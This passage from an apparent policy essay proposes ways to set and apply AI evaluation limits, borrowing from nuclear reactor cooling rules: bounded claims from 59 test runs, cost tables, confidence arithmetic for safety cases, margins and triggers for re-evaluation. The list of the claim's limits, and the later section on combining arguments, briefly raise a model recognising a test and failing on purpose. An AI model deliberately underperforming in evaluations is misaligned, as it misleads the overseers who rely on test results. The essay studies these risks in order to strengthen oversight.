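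Some safety engineers also object to fixing limits in advance. Their field uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) opposes a proposal to turn safety cases for AI into hard standards, because a safety case should change as engineers learn more about the system. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, saying that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and that its most accurate tests changed often.

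These are good reasons to revise limits, but not to let developers choose them after seeing the score. A regulator could fix the limit before each evaluation, change it between evaluations and publish its reasons. A temperature limit can last for decades because the metal does not change, but an AI limit may last only months, so the regulator would have to budget for frequent revisions.

A limit also needs a consequence for failing to meet it. Under the reactor rule, the NRC can restrict a plant's operation if the owner's cooling analysis does not meet requirements. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development if it could not implement adequate safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the current version, Anthropic promises delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused alone,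 the least careful ones would set the pace of development. If that is right, it is a reason for a regulator to set the same limits and consequences for everyone. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, graded 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used terms such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The grades cover the companies' written frameworks and don't measure what the companies do in practice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published new versions of their frameworks.

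A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other, but someone would still have to develop better ways of setting and applying limits.

### A bounded claim from 59 runs

Testers can still report coverage and confidence for anything they have sampled at random. Suppose they have searched for the best setup, frozen it and decided in advance to make 59 runs. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the same simulated network, and the model keeps no memory of earlier runs. If it never succeeds, they can publish this claim:

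> Model X, with its safeguards removed, using tool set T and up to 50 million tokens per run, did not complete attack N in any of 59 independent runs. With 95% confidence, its success rate per run under these conditions is below 5%.

Coverage here is the share of runs that would end without a successful attack, which is above 95%. The claim leaves out a great deal:

- A different prompt, tool or round of training might work, and so might a larger token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.
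- All 59 runs used one network, so they provide no random sample of networks.
- An attacker who tries repeatedly may have a much better chance than 5%.
- A person working with the model might succeed where the model alone fails.
- The model might have recognised the test and failed on purpose.
- The success rate on attack N does not show how much harm a real attacker could do.

The claim is still useful because another team can repeat the test. If that team succeeds with a different tool, everyone can see which condition made the difference. Other testers would have much less to check if the claim were that the model "lacks dangerous cyber capabilities."

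Sampling of this kind is fairly cheap. The table shows what a clean result would cost at three prices per run. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost $10 on average and $60 at most, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy was $168.

| Runs without a success | Success rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Cost at $10 a run | Cost at $60 a run | Cost at $168 a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
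| 59 | 5% | $590 | $3,540 | $9,912 |
| 299 | 1% | $2,990 | $17,940 | $50,232 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $29,950 | $179,700 | $503,160 |

The larger test costs about 51 times as much as the smallest and lowers the limit on the success rate fiftyfold, but it protects only against attackers with very small budgets. Testers need about 58 clean runs for every attempt an attacker can make, so 2,995 runs cover only 51 attempts, which would cost an attacker $510. To cover an attacker with $10,000, testers would need about 58,400 clean runs, or $584,000 at $10 each. A large developer could afford this for one setup and one task, but hardly for every combination.

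Testers could also express the result as a cost to the attacker. AISI's partner Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run, a success rate below 5% means each success costs more than $200 on average. If the rate is below 0.1%, each success costs more than $10,000 on average. A regulator could compare these figures with the budget in the threat model, although they apply only to the setup the testers sampled.

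AISI and Irregular found that raising the token limit first lowers the cost per success and then raises it. An attacker would choose the limit at which that cost is lowest, so testers should sample at that limit. If no attempt succeeds, testers can't measure where that limit is and would have to estimate it from easier tasks.

### Confidence in the rest of the argument

The 95% in such a claim describes how reliable the method behind it is, though readers may take it as the probability that the model is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by comparing a safety claim to a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sunshine, and past records may show that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. That record describes the reliability of the forecasting and is separate from the forecast itself, even if the forecast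 also contains a probability.

In the example with 59 runs, the 5% is part of the claim. The 95% confidence covers only the sampling, which is one step in the argument that attackers cannot use the model successfully. The argument also requires that the testers searched well, that the task resembles a real attack and that the model did not hide its abilities.

Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. This part had seven components, and the argument failed if any of them was wrong. They calculated that 95% confidence in all seven together would require about 99.3% confidence in each. If the components are independent, the combined confidence is 0.993^7, or 95.2%. Adding the seven 0.7% doubts gives nearly the same answer, a total doubt of 4.9%.

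By the same arithmetic, extra sampling can achieve little. If testers had 95% confidence in each of the seven components, they would have only 70% confidence in the whole. Raising one component, such as the sampling, to 99.9% would increase that to only 73%. The testers would do better to spend the money on whichever component they doubted most.

Overall confidence can be higher if the safety case contains separate arguments that would each be enough on their own. Two independent arguments, each with an 80% chance of being sound, would both fail only 4% of the time. For AI, independent arguments are hard to find. If a model can recognise tests, for instance, every argument based on its behaviour in tests could fail for the same reason.

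Obtaining the probabilities is harder. Barrett and colleagues tried estimating them with a panel of language models instead of human experts. Other people can reproduce such estimates, but the estimates may still be wrong. The paper says credible figures are very hard to obtain but still recommends trying to estimate them, because looking for doubts improves the argument.

Developers currently describe risk mostly in words. The European Commission's Code lets them express a risk as a numerical range or as "moderate" or "critical". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims and uses terms such as "somewhat likely" and "very unlikely". These terms avoid false precision, but readers cannot combine them into an overall estimate or check later whether things called "unlikely" happened too often. Adding rough numerical ranges to the words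 would help with both.

A developer can also report which capabilities it could not rule out. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI did not need to prove that Astra had these capabilities to reach this conclusion. A bounded claim is useful in such a decision because it can count as evidence against a capability without settling the question alone.

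### A ranked list of factors

Reactor engineers often rank the physical processes in an accident by how strongly they affect the cladding temperature, and spend most of their effort on the highest-ranked ones. AI testers could similarly rank the factors that affect a model's success, such as its tools, token budget, further training and human help. They would vary each factor over the range available to attackers and record how much the success rate changed. They would give priority to factors that had a large effect but had been little explored.

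Changing one factor at a time can rank the factors wrongly. A larger token budget may do little until the software can summarise a long history, so neither change looks important alone. Testing the factors in combination solves this but costs more. Six factors with two settings each make 64 combinations, and ten runs of each would cost about $6,400 at AISI's average price. That is enough runs to detect large effects but not small ones.

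Barrett and colleagues propose that developers rank doubts about a safety case by how much each could reduce confidence in the conclusion, whether it could break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be justified and how much work it would take to resolve. The ranking can include doubts that no test run measures, such as whether the threat model is right.

However, a ranked list contains only what someone has thought of, and it can go out of date quickly. Before November 2025, testers would have ranked the token budget low for hacking tasks, because many models soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens. Testers therefore need to repeat the ranking for each generation of models and let outsiders add to it. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to look for flaws in a company's safety case, and the EU Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. In the December 2025 assessment,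 most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

### Deliberate margins

Reactor analyses include safety margins in both the temperature limit and the analysts' assumptions. An AI developer could similarly act at a score below the one it considers dangerous, and give its testers more resources than it expects attackers to have.

Anthropic's earlier testing method used a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold and set aside 1% of computing for elicitation. In October 2024, the company replaced these fixed numbers with general requirements to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. It explained that specific methods could become outdated and that the science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

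The EU Code also requires a margin but doesn't give a number. The margin must allow for later improvements in capability, tests that fail to bring out what a model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration, which is probably the best basis for a number. METR (2025), in a model framework based on the Code, also asks for "appropriate safety margins". Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level, which provides a margin in time.

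Developers have reason to be wary of choosing a numerical margin. In AISI's example, a larger token budget might raise a score from 5% to 30%. If the danger threshold were 20%, a model would pass on its first score with a 10-point margin, although it could exceed the threshold with more tokens. No model could pass with a 25-point margin, because even a score of zero would be too close to the threshold. Ten points on a benchmark also have no known equivalent in harm, so nobody can say whether that margin is large or small.

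Even a rough numerical margin has an advantage over an "appropriate" one, because outsiders can check whether the developer kept to it and notice if the developer later reduces it. Testers could record how far other teams later raised the scores the testers had reported, and base the next margin on the largest increases. Until they have this record, they should describe the margin as a judgement, and a regulator should be able to overrule it.

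### When to repeat the analysis

The reactor rule contains a numerical trigger for reviewing the analysis. Under federal regulation 10 CFR 50.46(a)(3), plant owners must estimate how every change to the calculation method, and every error in it, affects the calculated peak cladding temperature. A change or error is significant if it shifts that temperature by more than 50°F. Several smaller ones are also significant if their effects total more than 50°F, with decreases added rather than subtracted.

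Suppose an owner corrects one error that raises the calculated temperature by 30°F and another that lowers it by 25°F. The net change is 5°F, but the rule adds the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, so the total is 55°F and the owner must report it. This way, a calculation with large errors doesn't look reliable just because the errors offset each other.

The owner reports a significant change within 30 days and proposes a schedule for a new analysis or other action. At least once a year, the owner also reports smaller changes that affect the temperature. If the corrected result breaks a safety limit, the owner must propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance.

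An AI rule could work in much the same way. After each full evaluation, the developer would record changes to the model, its tools and its test methods, and keep a running total of their estimated effects on the success rate. If the total exceeded a threshold the regulator had chosen in advance, say 5 percentage points, the developer would have 30 days to report it and schedule a new evaluation.

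AI test results are noisy, which makes this part harder to copy. A reactor code gives the same temperature for the same inputs, so an owner can isolate the effect of a single correction. An AI tester would need about 1,090 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 25%. Adding up the sizes of the measured changes without their signs also adds up the noise. If a developer made ten updates that had no effect, and measured each with a standard error of one percentage point, the total would still average about 8 points.

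A better trigger would compare each new version with the last fully evaluated one on the same tasks. Changes in opposite directions could then cancel out, so the developer should also report every large change separately. The nuclear method of adding up the effects would work better for known errors in the test itself, such as a broken tool or a wrong answer key, because testers can often rescore the old runs.

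The EU Code already has a trigger of this kind, but without a number. Developers must update their safety report when something materially undermines their reasons for considering the model acceptable. The examples in the Code's Safety & Security Chapter include further training, new tools, more computing at test time, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

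The Code lets developers skip parts of the process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Running these benchmarks takes less work than a full evaluation, but a model could meet this condition and still gain more from tools or long runs than its predecessor did. The Code partly addresses this by excluding models with known differences that could materially increase the risk.

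Company rules have become less numerical here too. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after six months of improvements to a trained model or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency. The current policy requires a general risk report every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis when the company releases a model it judges significantly more capable, or within 30 days of judging that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks.

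Feakins and colleagues would go further than repeating the tests. They think a safety case should begin during development and continue until the system is retired, because engineers make an aircraft safe through many design decisions, not only by showing that it does not crash in tests. For AI, the safety case would include decisions about what data to train on and which dangerous skills to leave out. This would give a regulator some evidence that does not depend on how well the testers searched.

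Some of the most important changes will happen outside the company. A new technique published by an outsider can make an AI evaluation outdated overnight, but it does not make the reactor owner's calculation, which the 50°F rule covers, less accurate. The EU Code counts better evaluation methods as a reason for an update, but the developer has to notice them first. A regulator could ask independent teams to keep attacking certified models, and require a new evaluation whenever a team beats the published result by more than the margin.
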